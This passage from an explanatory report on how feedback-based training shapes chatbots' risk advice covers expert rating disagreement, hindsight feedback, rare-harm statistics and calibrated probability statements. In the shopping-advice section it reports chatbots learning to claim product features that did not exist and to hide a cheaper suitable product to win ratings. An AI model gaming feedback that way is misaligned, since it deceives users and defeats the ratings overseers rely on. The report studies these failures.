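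The corrected result can depend on which expert rates the anchor items. Suppose three experts choose the reassuring answer on 10, 25 and 50 percent of the anchors. If 70 percent of lay raters chose the reassuring answer on the new item, that figure would be corrected to 15, 34 or 61 percent, depending on the expert. The developer should find out who is right if the experts differ because one of them misjudges the danger. But if they differ over how much weight to give a user's independence, subtracting the offset replaces the lay raters' values with those of the expert the developer hired.

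Jafari and colleagues recommend keeping such disagreement in the data. Experts would state their outlook before rating, and developers would record scores separately for each outlook instead of averaging them. A crisis line could then give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits its callers, and any developer could send the most disputed cases to a human. This makes sense for differences in values but handles factual disputes poorly, because a false belief about carbon monoxide would be kept as one more outlook. A general chatbot also has to give each user an answer, often with no way to identify which outlook suits them.

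Another response is to ask narrower questions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician judgments of whether an answer met a criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. If they had passed answers at random at their overall rate of 77 percent, two physicians would have disagreed about 35 percent of the time.

Physicians disagreed in 28.0 percent of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2 percent when nothing was uncertain. Genuine medical uncertainty made almost no difference (13.4 percent). Supplying missing details, such as the size of the generator and the garage, should therefore help. But it would not remove most of the disagreement, because these categories of uncertainty explained only about 3 percent of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

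Experts asked to rate the parts of a judgment separately do not always judge them separately. The psychiatrists, one of whom said "There's no blood test for a good response," rated the severity and likelihood of a potential harm, the two components of actual risk. Their scores for the two correlated at 0.914, so they seem to have given one general impression of danger twice.

### Which question to ask an expert

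Experts' overall preferences are the least useful guide to safety, because they reflect a taste for clear or thorough prose as well as knowledge of the danger. They are more useful for choosing between answers that have already passed a check for accuracy and harm.

Ratings on a single criterion work best when the expert can find the answer in the text. For example, "Does it tell the user to move the generator outside, before any other advice?" leaves little room for interpretation, while "Does it set appropriate boundaries?" can lead to the same dispute that divided the psychiatrists. A developer who asks the second question should expect the answers to reflect the experts' values and should report whose values they are.

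The size of the danger is a matter of fact, so a developer could ask several toxicologists to estimate it: "If 1,000 people each ran a 5-kilowatt petrol generator for two hours in a two-car garage with the door open, how many would die?" Each would give a range, and the developer could use Cooke's method to weight the ranges by the toxicologists' accuracy on similar questions with known answers. The developer could then mark "that should be fine" as false reassurance without asking the toxicologists which answer they liked or whether having light and heat is worth the risk.

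## Judging answers by what happens afterwards

Even a good toxicologist can only predict how many people would die from running generators in their garages. Developers could instead collect feedback after users have acted on an answer and know the result. This works best when results are quick, frequent and easy to see, as when a shop's chatbot recommends the wrong television. Deaths from generators and flights are rare, and the people who die can't leave feedback.

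### Foresight and hindsight

Ordinary RLHF asks for a rating straight after the conversation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose asking later (the name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). They define the user's utility as everything good or bad that follows the conversation, with later events counting for less:

U = Σ γ^t × r(s_t, a_t).

Here s_t is the state of the world at time t, a_t is what the user does, r is how good or bad that is for the user, and γ is a discount factor below 1. A rating can estimate this utility in two ways:

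- foresight value = expected utility, given what the rater believes after reading the answer
- hindsight value = expected utility, given what a separate model of the world predicts

Whether raters use foresight or hindsight, the answer affects what the user does. With foresight, it also affects what the rater expects to happen. A rater who was vaguely worried about exhaust may stop worrying after reading "that should be fine", and then rate the answer highly because it was reassuring. With hindsight, the rater judges what happened, and the gas fills the garage even if the answer said it would be fine.

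Hindsight also has to reach far enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if raters see only the first N steps, the estimated difference between two models can be wrong by up to

γ^(N+1) × (best reward − worst reward) / (1 − γ).

If each step is a day and γ is 0.99, judging an answer after a week could miss 92 percent of the largest possible difference, and judging it after 90 days could miss 40 percent. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, and the normal range ends at 7.3. A satisfaction survey in the first week would probably have found nothing wrong.

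### Shopping advice before and after the purchase

Liang and colleagues tested hindsight on chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. None of the tasks involved physical danger. In the shopping task, a customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can buy one of three products or nothing. Only the chatbot can see the full list of features. True utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

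The researchers trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on the choices of customers simulated by a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, which also predicted the outcomes. Each customer compared two shops' chatbots, either right after the conversation or after learning whether the purchase met their requirement.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. Llama-2-7B ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71, so at least 71 percent of customers must have bought something unsuitable. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but true utility rose to 0.18. Restaurant and course advice showed the same pattern.

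The researchers then had 200 people play the customer with two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
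| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for RLHF. People could not tell the better adviser from the worse one until they saw the results, so collecting more ratings before then would not have helped.

In hindsight, customers could judge only the product they bought, and one chatbot learned to exploit this. When a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, the chatbot recommended a $950 model as the only suitable option, although another cost $770. The customer got adjustable racks and never learned about the cheaper machine. Similarly, a traveller who drives 1,000 km on a chatbot's advice and arrives safely doesn't learn that flying would have been safer.

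### Why one good outcome proves little

A single purchase is enough to expose a false claim that a television has 8K resolution, because the television either has it or doesn't. A single outcome is less likely to expose false reassurance about a dangerous risk, because most people who take such a risk come to no harm.

Suppose, as before, that running a generator in a particular garage has a 1 percent chance of killing someone. If 100 owners follow the reassuring answer, about 99 will have light, heat and dry clothes, and a better evening than owners who went out into the storm. If raters compare one outcome from each group, they will prefer the reassuring answer about 99 times in 100. In the Bradley-Terry model, that is a reward gap of ln 99 ≈ 4.6, so hindsight makes the feedback worse than it was with uninformed raters, who produced a gap of 0.405.

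The definition of hindsight value avoids this problem because it averages over everything that could happen, weighted by how bad it would be. If staying dry is worth 1 point and a death costs a million, the average for the garage is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ −9,999.

A developer would therefore need to assign numerical values to outcomes instead of counting votes, and to collect enough cases to include some deaths. Even among 100 owners who each have a 1 percent risk of dying, there is a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) that nobody dies.

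### A truthful judge who distorts the odds

Comparisons can misrepresent frequencies even if the judge sees every outcome and never makes a mistake. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, using a simulated robot arm that pushes a small cube past an object it must not touch. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to read a description of the push and give the probability of each of 12 outcomes. Nine of these were hazards, in which the cube fell or hit the object. The researchers knew the true probabilities because they simulated each push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and measurement error. On new layouts, the model's hazard probabilities were off by only 2.4 percentage points on average.

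They then continued training with comparisons. The judge saw what had happened and picked whichever of two descriptions was closer to it. This moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that occurred in none of the 80 simulations of that push. Training on the actual outcomes kept the misplaced probability at or below 1.4 points.

A simpler example shows why. Suppose a cube stops on the target 90 percent of the time and falls off the table 10 percent of the time. If the only descriptions compared are "on the target" and "off the table", the first wins 90 percent of the time, and the Bradley-Terry model gives it the correct probability. Now add a third description, "at the edge of the table", which is never true. When the cube stops on the target, "at the edge" beats "off the table" because it is closer to the truth. When the cube falls, "at the edge" beats "on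 the target" for the same reason. If each pair appears equally often, the best-fitting probabilities are as follows.

| Outcome | How often it happens | Probability learned from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| On the target | 90% | 81% |
| At the edge of the table | 0% | 16% |
| Off the table | 10% | 3% |

An outcome can win a comparison by being less wrong than its rival, so its wins don't show how often it happens. More comparisons don't help, because training approaches these inaccurate probabilities as the data grow. Shi and colleagues did get accurate probabilities from the same comparisons by using a formula that accounted for the judge's rule, but developers seldom know the rule that human raters follow.

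In the robot experiment, the distortion made the model too cautious. The model was set to carry out a push if it predicted a hazard probability of 23 percent or less. After training on comparisons, it wrongly rejected about 13 percent of pushes, up from 1.7 percent. For one push with a true hazard probability of 20.0 percent, it predicted 36.7 percent. Whether the model overstates or understates risk depends on which outcomes receive the misplaced probability. In the three-outcome example, it understates the risk of a fall by a factor of three, although Shi and colleagues did not test whether this happens in practice.

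The evidence comes from one small model, one simulated task and one automated judge. Much of the excess caution came from four physically impossible outcomes, such as a cube that drops below the table and also ends up on it. When the researchers removed these, about 29 points of probability were still misplaced, but this did little harm to decisions. Resetting the 23 percent threshold also removed most of the harm, but that requires knowing the true frequencies, which the comparisons were supposed to replace.

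### How many cases a rare harm needs

If comparing answers doesn't reveal how often they lead to harm, developers have to count outcomes. Suppose 300,000 people follow an answer and nobody dies. If each person's risk of death were p, the chance of seeing no deaths would be (1 − p)^300,000, which falls below 5 percent once p exceeds about 3/300,000, or 1 in 100,000. The data therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only risks above that level. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported operations without complications.

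A 1 in 100,000 risk of death is 10 micromorts, more than the risk of driving 1,000 km in the United States. Showing that a flight carries no more than its actual risk of 0.08 micromorts would take about 37 million flights without a death. Kalra and Paddock similarly concluded in *Driving to Safety* that test driving alone could not demonstrate the safety of driverless cars, because it would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

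Early trials of medical chatbots are much smaller. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians monitored all the conversations. No conversation met the preset safety criteria for being stopped, but the physicians had to correct or supplement up to six. By the rule of three, about 3 percent of conversations could still need stopping. Hits Radio's headline, *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, therefore claims more than a trial of 98 patients can show. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking of any report of zero harm how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many people they followed and for how long.

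Comparing two answers takes even more cases. *Statistical primer* gives a standard formula for the number of people needed in each group to tell two proportions apart. For rare events it is approximately

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)².

The constants correspond to a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Telling a risk of 1 in 100,000 from 2 in 100,000 requires an n of about 2.4 million per group, and researchers would then be comparing about 24 deaths with 47. The numbers are manageable for common harms. According to *Statistician expert witnesses in agreement on relative hazards*, 870 patients in total are enough to tell a rate of 1 in 10 from 1 in 20.

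*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends that, when nobody has been harmed yet, researchers combine the count with what they already know. It warns against using the upper limit as a cautious estimate. A chatbot that had data on only 300,000 flights and quoted the upper limit of 10 micromorts would tell travellers that flying is more dangerous than driving 1,000 km. For the generator, the prior knowledge could be the toxicologists' estimates.

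### Near misses and injury records

Near misses are more common than deaths, so a study that counts them needs fewer users. If carbon monoxide alarms went off 100 times as often as people died, detecting a difference between 1 alarm per 1,000 users and 2 per 1,000 would take about 23,500 users per group. Detecting the same twofold difference in deaths would take about 2.4 million. But reported near misses can rise when danger falls, because people without an alarm have none to report. An answer that persuades people to buy an alarm will lead to more reports of alarms going off and fewer deaths.

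Public injury records include deaths, but they seldom show how many people took the same risk without harm, or whether the victim had consulted a chatbot. Voluntary reports are worse. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that medical regulators advise against using them to estimate how common a side effect is. *Missing data as data* makes a related point about burglaries. If 99 percent of a city's residents report that they have had none, burglary must be rare there, but if only 10 percent report this, we know little about the other 90 percent.

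Some harm will also follow an answer by coincidence. *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China* calculates that about seven in a million vaccinated men aged 25 or over in Beijing would have a sudden cardiac death within a week even if the vaccine were harmless. In 2006, Israel interrupted a flu vaccination campaign after four people died within 24 hours of their injections, and investigators later found the deaths were coincidental. A developer who followed a million similar men for a week after they asked a chatbot about chest pain would expect at least seven sudden cardiac deaths, and probably more, since people with chest pain are more likely to have heart disease.

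### What people decide after using a chatbot

An answer can cause harm only if it changes what someone does, so a trial can reasonably measure users' decisions, which are common enough to study, instead of injuries. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Oxford trial with 1,298 people in the UK. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, usually an internet search. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, then chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Doctors had agreed in advance on the best action for each scenario.

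| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using the models chose the best action no more often than the control group, and were less likely to name a relevant condition. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. A developer who tested only the models' answers would have missed most of this problem.

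In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of conversations, well below their rate when tested without users, partly because users left out symptoms. Users then often left the condition out of their final response. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

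The trial measured decisions directly, but the patients were imaginary. Bean and colleagues chose written scenarios to avoid putting anyone at risk, so participants felt none of the fear or urgency of a real emergency. The "best" action was based on doctors' judgment rather than on what happened to patients. The models date from 2024. Newer ones would probably do better alone, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether people using them would also do better.

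*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 sessions by real users of a public symptom checker. It recorded the care they said they intended to seek, which may differ from what they did. Users also chose between a questionnaire and a chatbot, so differences between the two groups may reflect who chose each tool rather than the tools themselves. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues that also examined the care patients received. That study found that an AI symptom checker reduced uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health services. This is more encouraging than the Oxford result, but a dedicated symptom checker may ask for details that users of a general chatbot leave out.

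Random assignment removes the bias that arises when people choose their own tool, but a trial must also measure safety to show whether a tool makes people safer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients. Its main measures were consultation time, coordination of care and ease of communication, all of which a chatbot could improve without making anyone safer.

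### Simulated people and simulated results

Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes to avoid both the wait and the danger. They argue that errors in the simulation do limited damage because the chatbot's answers can't influence those errors. One result supports this: training still produced a positive true utility (0.12) when the chatbot's own small model predicted the outcomes. But errors that the answers don't influence can still favour the wrong answer. If the simulator has learned from ordinary text that running a generator in a garage is safe with the door open, its simulated generator owners will survive and false reassurance will score well.

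A simulator can also become less accurate as training changes the model. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), one model proposed ways to improve language models and another predicted how well each would work. Early in training, 18 percent of the proposals that the predictor rewarded turned out worse than their group's average. This share rose to 55 percent by the end of the measured period, as the proposals became less like those the predictor had learned from. It stayed between 30 and 36 percent when the researchers kept updating the predictor with real results. Such results are the hardest part of this method to get when the hazard is lethal.

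Simulated people are not always a reliable substitute for real ones. Liang and colleagues compared simulated customers with real ones in ten shopping scenarios, and the simulated preference matched the human majority in all ten. But when Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models, the simulated patients chose the best action 57.3 percent of the time, more often than people did. They were also unnaturally uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all of them chose correctly or none did. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of real users. Picking a product from a short list is probably much easier to imitate than describing a headache.

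### Training on delayed consequences

Researchers have made more progress on delay in AI agents, which carry out long series of actions. When the result arrives only at the end, training has to identify which actions contributed to it. An action's immediate effect can be misleading. In one household task from *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), an agent had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet, but first put it away cold. An automated judge scored this mistake 0.90 and opening the microwave 0.18 when it was given only each action's immediate effect. When it was given the whole task, it scored opening the microwave 0.76.

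*RELACE* (2026) reassesses each step by comparing how likely the model was to take an action with how likely it would have been had it known the final result. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) also compares a model's choices with those it would make in hindsight. In *Prospective Hindsight* (2026), the agent predicts whether each action will succeed, and training gives a different weight to the cases where it was wrong. If this method were applied to advice, it would single out confident reassurance that was followed by a bad outcome, as long as someone recorded the outcome.

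Other systems learn from real events. *FutureWorld* (2026) has agents estimate the probability of future public events and rewards them once the outcome is known. This harms nobody because the forecasts don't affect the events. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) learns from whatever follows an answer, such as the user's next message. That message arrives too soon to help with the generator, since the owner may write "Thanks!" before starting the engine.

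A model can recognize a delayed consequence without acting on it. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had 16 leading models run the buying desk of a simulated food wholesaler for 90 days. If the wholesaler delivered too little, customers ordered less in the following weeks. Only three models made more money on average than a simple fixed rule. In a closer analysis of nine models, the model wrote a note linking falling orders to earlier shortfalls in 21.4 percent of the relevant runs. It wrote such a note and then protected all its customers within three days in only 3.7 percent.

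The researchers then trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, by restarting the simulation from saved mornings. From each one, the model played the remaining weeks four times under identical conditions, and training favoured the runs that made more profit than an earlier run. On a business it had never seen, the trained model withdrew customers' protection 1.0 times per quarter instead of 5.8. Quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 3 in 12 to 1 in 12. The gain in profit was uncertain, at $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133. An earlier attempt to reward a daily substitute for profit had raised the daily scores but lowered profit over the 90 days.

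This method requires replaying the same situation with a different decision, which nobody can do for a family that has spent the night above a running generator.

### Learning from real users

Without replay, developers have to compare different people who received different answers. Suppose a chatbot warns everyone who mentions running a generator in a garage and reassures everyone whose generator is already outside. Some people in the first group will ignore the warning and die, but almost nobody in the second group will die. Deaths would therefore be far more common after warnings than after reassurance, and a model trained on this data without correcting for the difference in danger would learn to stop warning people. The comparison is confounded because the danger that prompted the warnings also caused the deaths.

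Randomly assigning the two answers would remove the confounding, but the developer would have to give some people advice it knew could kill them. If the risk of death were 1 percent in the garage and almost zero outside, a trial would need about 780 people in each group, and about eight people in the garage group would die. Studying harm that has already happened avoids this, but developers would have to link private conversations to medical or death records, which is usually impossible once names have been removed to protect users. A follow-up survey needs no medical records, but mostly survivors would answer it. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time the results arrive. When Illingworth put the bromide question to four chatbots in 2026, none repeated the mistake.

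Developers can ethically randomise between answers that are all accurate. They could test whether a kind explanation or a curt order persuades more people to move the generator by asking users an hour later, with their consent, where the generator is. Anyone who replied "in the garage" would immediately get another warning. About 900 users per group would be enough to detect a fall from 20 to 15 percent in the share who leave it in the garage. Developers could then multiply that difference by an expert estimate of the risk, here 10,000 micromorts, to get an average reduction of 500 micromorts per person without having to count deaths.

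## Stating the size of a risk accurately

A model with a good estimate of a risk, from outcome data or experts, can still mislead people by how it words that estimate. If 1 in 100 owners who run a generator in the garage will die, "you'll probably be fine" is true but dangerous. Calibrated disclosure means telling users how likely a harm is, how severe it would be, how uncertain the estimate is and what would reduce the risk, without distorting any of these to soothe or frighten them. The name comes from calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often events occur. If a calibrated model gives each of many events a 2 percent chance, about 2 in 100 of them should happen.

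### The two answers rewritten

A calibrated answer to the generator question might be:

"No, running it in the garage could kill you and anyone in the house, even with the door open. In US government tests with the garage door at least partly open, carbon monoxide reached 1,500 parts per million in the garage and 150 to 200 in the house. About 100 can make people ill after an hour and a half. Nobody knows the exact chance of death in your garage, because it depends on the generator and the space. The generator should be outside, at least 20 feet (6 metres) from the house and away from windows, and the house should have battery-powered carbon monoxide alarms. If one sounds, you should get outside and call for help."

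The test figures come from NIST, the US measurement institute, which ran generators in the attached garage of a test house. NIST warns that results may differ with other generators and conditions. In at least one test, the garage's bay door was open only 0.6 metres. The answer gives no probability of death because nobody has measured one, and calibrated disclosure doesn't require making one up.

Accident records support the rest of the advice. Hnatov (2022), in *Fatal Incidents Associated with Non-Fire Carbon Monoxide Poisoning from Engine-Driven Generators*, counted 581 deaths in fixed-structure homes from 2011 to 2021. Among the deaths for which investigators had the information, 68 percent involved no apparent attempt at ventilation. In the remaining third or so, people had tried to ventilate, which shows that ventilation can fail but not how often it does.

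CPSC recommends alarms on every level of the home and outside sleeping areas, but they are only a backup. Of 40 people known to have died with an alarm present, 18 had one that didn't work. In 13 other deaths the alarm sounded, but people misunderstood it or switched it off, or the victim was in the garage while the alarm was in the house.

For the flight question, the death rates given at the start support this answer:

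"No, driving is more dangerous. If people made 10 million drives of 1,000 km in the United States, about 40 to 70 people would die, depending on whether you count pedestrians and other road users. If 10 million people each took one airline flight, about 1 would die. Your own risk on the road depends on the route and how you drive, but careful driving is unlikely to close a gap that large. Driving also causes many serious injuries not counted here. A direct flight is safer than one with a connection. If you do drive, wearing a seat belt and stopping when you are tired will lower your risk."

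Both risks have the same denominator, so the traveller can compare them directly. The range for the road risk is wide, but every value in it gives the same answer.

### The contraceptive pill scare

On 19 October 1995, the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that newer, third-generation contraceptive pills doubled the risk of a blood clot. According to *Making sense of health statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2009), about 1 in 7,000 women on the previous type of pill had a clot, compared with 2 in 7,000 on the newer type. This was a relative increase of 100 percent and an absolute increase of 1 in 7,000, or 0.014 percentage points.

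The Independent reported that BPAS, a British abortion provider, had found that 41 percent of women stopped taking the pill immediately and 61 percent did not finish their course. If the women were mainly BPAS's own patients, the figures would overstate how many stopped. Gigerenzer cites an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year.

*Health information and health outcomes* (Del Bono, Francesconi and Best, 2011) provides the best evidence that the warning caused extra pregnancies. It compares women who conceived just before the announcement with those who conceived just after it, assuming that little else changed between the two dates. Over the next five months, conceptions rose by more than 7 percent, abortions by more than 9 percent and births by 6 to 7 percent. Most of the effect was among women under 25 and women of lower socioeconomic status. Later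 research disproved the studies behind the warning.

*The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use* (1997) complicates the story that women abandoned the pill in panic. It found that the number of women prescribed the pill hardly changed, and that most of the change in prescriptions was a switch to the older type. Both accounts could be true if some women stopped in the middle of a packet or switched incorrectly. The paper recommends that in any future scare, doctors warn women that the pill can fail if they don't switch correctly.

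Gigerenzer believes that reporting the absolute increase would have prevented the panic. This is plausible, but nobody tested an alternative warning. Women also needed to know that they should finish the packet and that pregnancy raises the risk of a clot by more than either pill does, and the absolute figure alone would have left out both.

Doctors misread relative figures too. Gigerenzer describes a study of 150 gynaecologists, a third of whom did not understand the claim that breast screening reduces deaths from breast cancer by 25 percent. Most of that third believed that screening 1,000 women would prevent 250 deaths. The best estimate was about 1, since a fall from 4 deaths per 1,000 women to 3 is a 25 percent reduction.

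### Frequencies and comparisons

Accurate survival rates can also mislead. While running for US president in 2007, Rudy Giuliani said that his chance of surviving prostate cancer was 82 percent in the United States and would have been only 44 percent in England. Death rates from the disease were about the same in the two countries. Gigerenzer explains part of the difference in survival rates with two groups of men who all die of prostate cancer at 70. The five-year survival rate is 0 percent if doctors find the cancer at 67 and 100 percent if screening finds it at 60, although both groups die at the same age.

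Natural frequencies make this kind of reasoning easier by counting people instead of combining percentages. Suppose 2 percent of people who ask a symptom checker about chest pain are having a heart attack. The checker flags 90 percent of them, but also 10 percent of everyone else. Most people would struggle to work out from these percentages how worried a flagged person should be. In natural frequencies, 20 of every 1,000 people are having a heart attack, and the checker flags 18 of them along with 98 of the other 980. So 18 of the 116 flagged people, or about 16 percent, are having a heart attack. A flagged person is therefore far from certain to be having one, but still has ample reason to go to hospital.

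Comparing an unfamiliar risk with a known one can help only if both figures measure the same thing. *The Origins and Proliferation of Unfounded Comparisons Regarding the Safety of Mifepristone* traces the claim that this abortion drug is safer than penicillin to a 2003 newspaper article. A doctor had compared a death rate of just under 1 in 100,000 for abortion with an unsourced rate of 2 in 100,000 for penicillin, though people who take penicillin may be sicker to begin with. Later comparisons with Viagra and paracetamol also used rates from different studies, periods and populations. Comparing driving with flying is more useful because the traveller is choosing between the two.

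### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experts often fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531.

In the first experiment, participants read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in the UK, 1,484,000. One group saw only the figure. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third also read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the number was 4.52 with the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague caveat. Only the caveat lowered trust by a statistically significant amount.

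Across the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and the caveat lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number (−0.03), while the caveat lowered it slightly (−0.21). On the BBC website, adding a range to the unemployment rate made readers see it as less certain without measurably reducing their trust.

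Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found similar results with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17 percent of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of 7, and a vague caveat lowered it by 0.26. The caveat also slightly reduced trust in the source, but the range did not. In a second study, in the UK, the range did not measurably lower trust, even when the number was a forecast.

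Averages don't show that people disagree about what a range signals. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in earlier studies of environmental risks, 25 to 49 percent of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 percent took it as a sign of the opposite. All these experiments concerned published statistics, and someone asking about their own garage may react differently. Still, a chatbot that knows the range should give it, because saying "it could be higher or lower" reduces trust more and tells the user less.

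### How models put probabilities into words

Chatbots often describe risks in words such as "unlikely". *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested whether nine models choose such words accurately. The researchers simulated the output of a forecasting system by drawing 100 probabilities around a known value between 5 and 95 percent. The draws were tightly clustered for forecasts meant to be certain and spread out for the others. Each model then chose one of seven phrases for likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for uncertainty. They repeated the test in six settings, including floods, cancer and restaurant recommendations.

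The calibration score measures whether stronger words went with higher numbers, with a penalty for phrases the model never used. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Model | Likelihood | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek R1-7B | 0.18 | 0.28 |

GPT-5.4 always chose the same phrase for the same input, and its choices were within 8 percentage points of expert definitions on average. Seven of the other models were off by 24 to 41 points. All nine tended to overstate likelihood, though GPT-5.4 did so by only 1 point. For uncertainty, every model defaulted to moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", regardless of the data. Giving the models the exact summary figures didn't help, so they seem to have trouble choosing the words. The uncertainty scores were low partly because of how the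 researchers defined uncertainty, and another definition raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57.

Most of the models were small, and the test did not include any probability near those of everyday deadly risks. Verbal phrases would be of little use for such risks anyway, because dying on a 1,000 km drive and dying on a flight are both "exceptionally unlikely". A model could choose the right phrase for each, and the traveller still could not tell that the risks differ.

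Models may state risks more accurately when they give numbers. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, had 17 models predict facts about people in US census data, such as whether someone earned over $50,000. The researchers read each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to two multiple-choice answers. Pretrained models were too unsure, and chat-trained models were too confident. When they asked the models for a numerical probability instead, the chat-trained models became much better calibrated.

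A probability can be well calibrated and still not be useful to a particular person. Cruz and colleagues point out that a model is perfectly calibrated if it gives everyone the average rate. The average risk of using a generator would badly mislead someone about to start one in a garage.

### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Developers can train a model to state probabilities accurately with a scoring rule, which compares each stated probability with what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the two, counting the outcome as 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If the true risk is p and the model states q, the expected penalty is

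p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The model can't change the first term, so it minimizes its expected penalty by stating the true risk. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The logarithmic rule is another, with a penalty of −ln(q) if the harm occurs and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. The table gives the expected penalties when the true risk is 2 percent.

| Stated risk | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
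|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0200 | infinite |
| 1 in a million | 0.0200 | 0.276 |
| 2% (true) | 0.0196 | 0.098 |
| 20% | 0.0520 | 0.251 |

When the true risk is 2 percent, claiming there is no risk adds only 0.0004 to the Brier penalty compared with stating the true figure, while claiming 20 percent adds 0.0324, or 81 times as much. The penalty for false reassurance about rare harms is therefore very small. For the 1,000 km drive, stating a risk of zero would add about 5 in 100 billion, far too little to affect training.

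Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty for stating zero risk is unlimited, and "1 in a million" scores slightly worse than "20 percent". But the large penalty applies only if someone is harmed. If 100 owners run generators in their garages and all survive, a model that told each of them the risk was zero would get a perfect score. Developers with a reliable estimate of the risk could avoid this by using it to calculate the expected penalty instead of waiting for outcomes.

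### Training with scoring rules

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used the Brier rule to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions and state its confidence, q, in each answer. The reward was 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. They compared this method, RLCR, with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were correct.

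| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on new tasks | Calibration error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA, the question set used in training, with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks, ordinary training made calibration worse than in the pretrained model. RLCR roughly halved the error on those tasks, to 0.21, which is still large for someone relying on the model's stated confidence.

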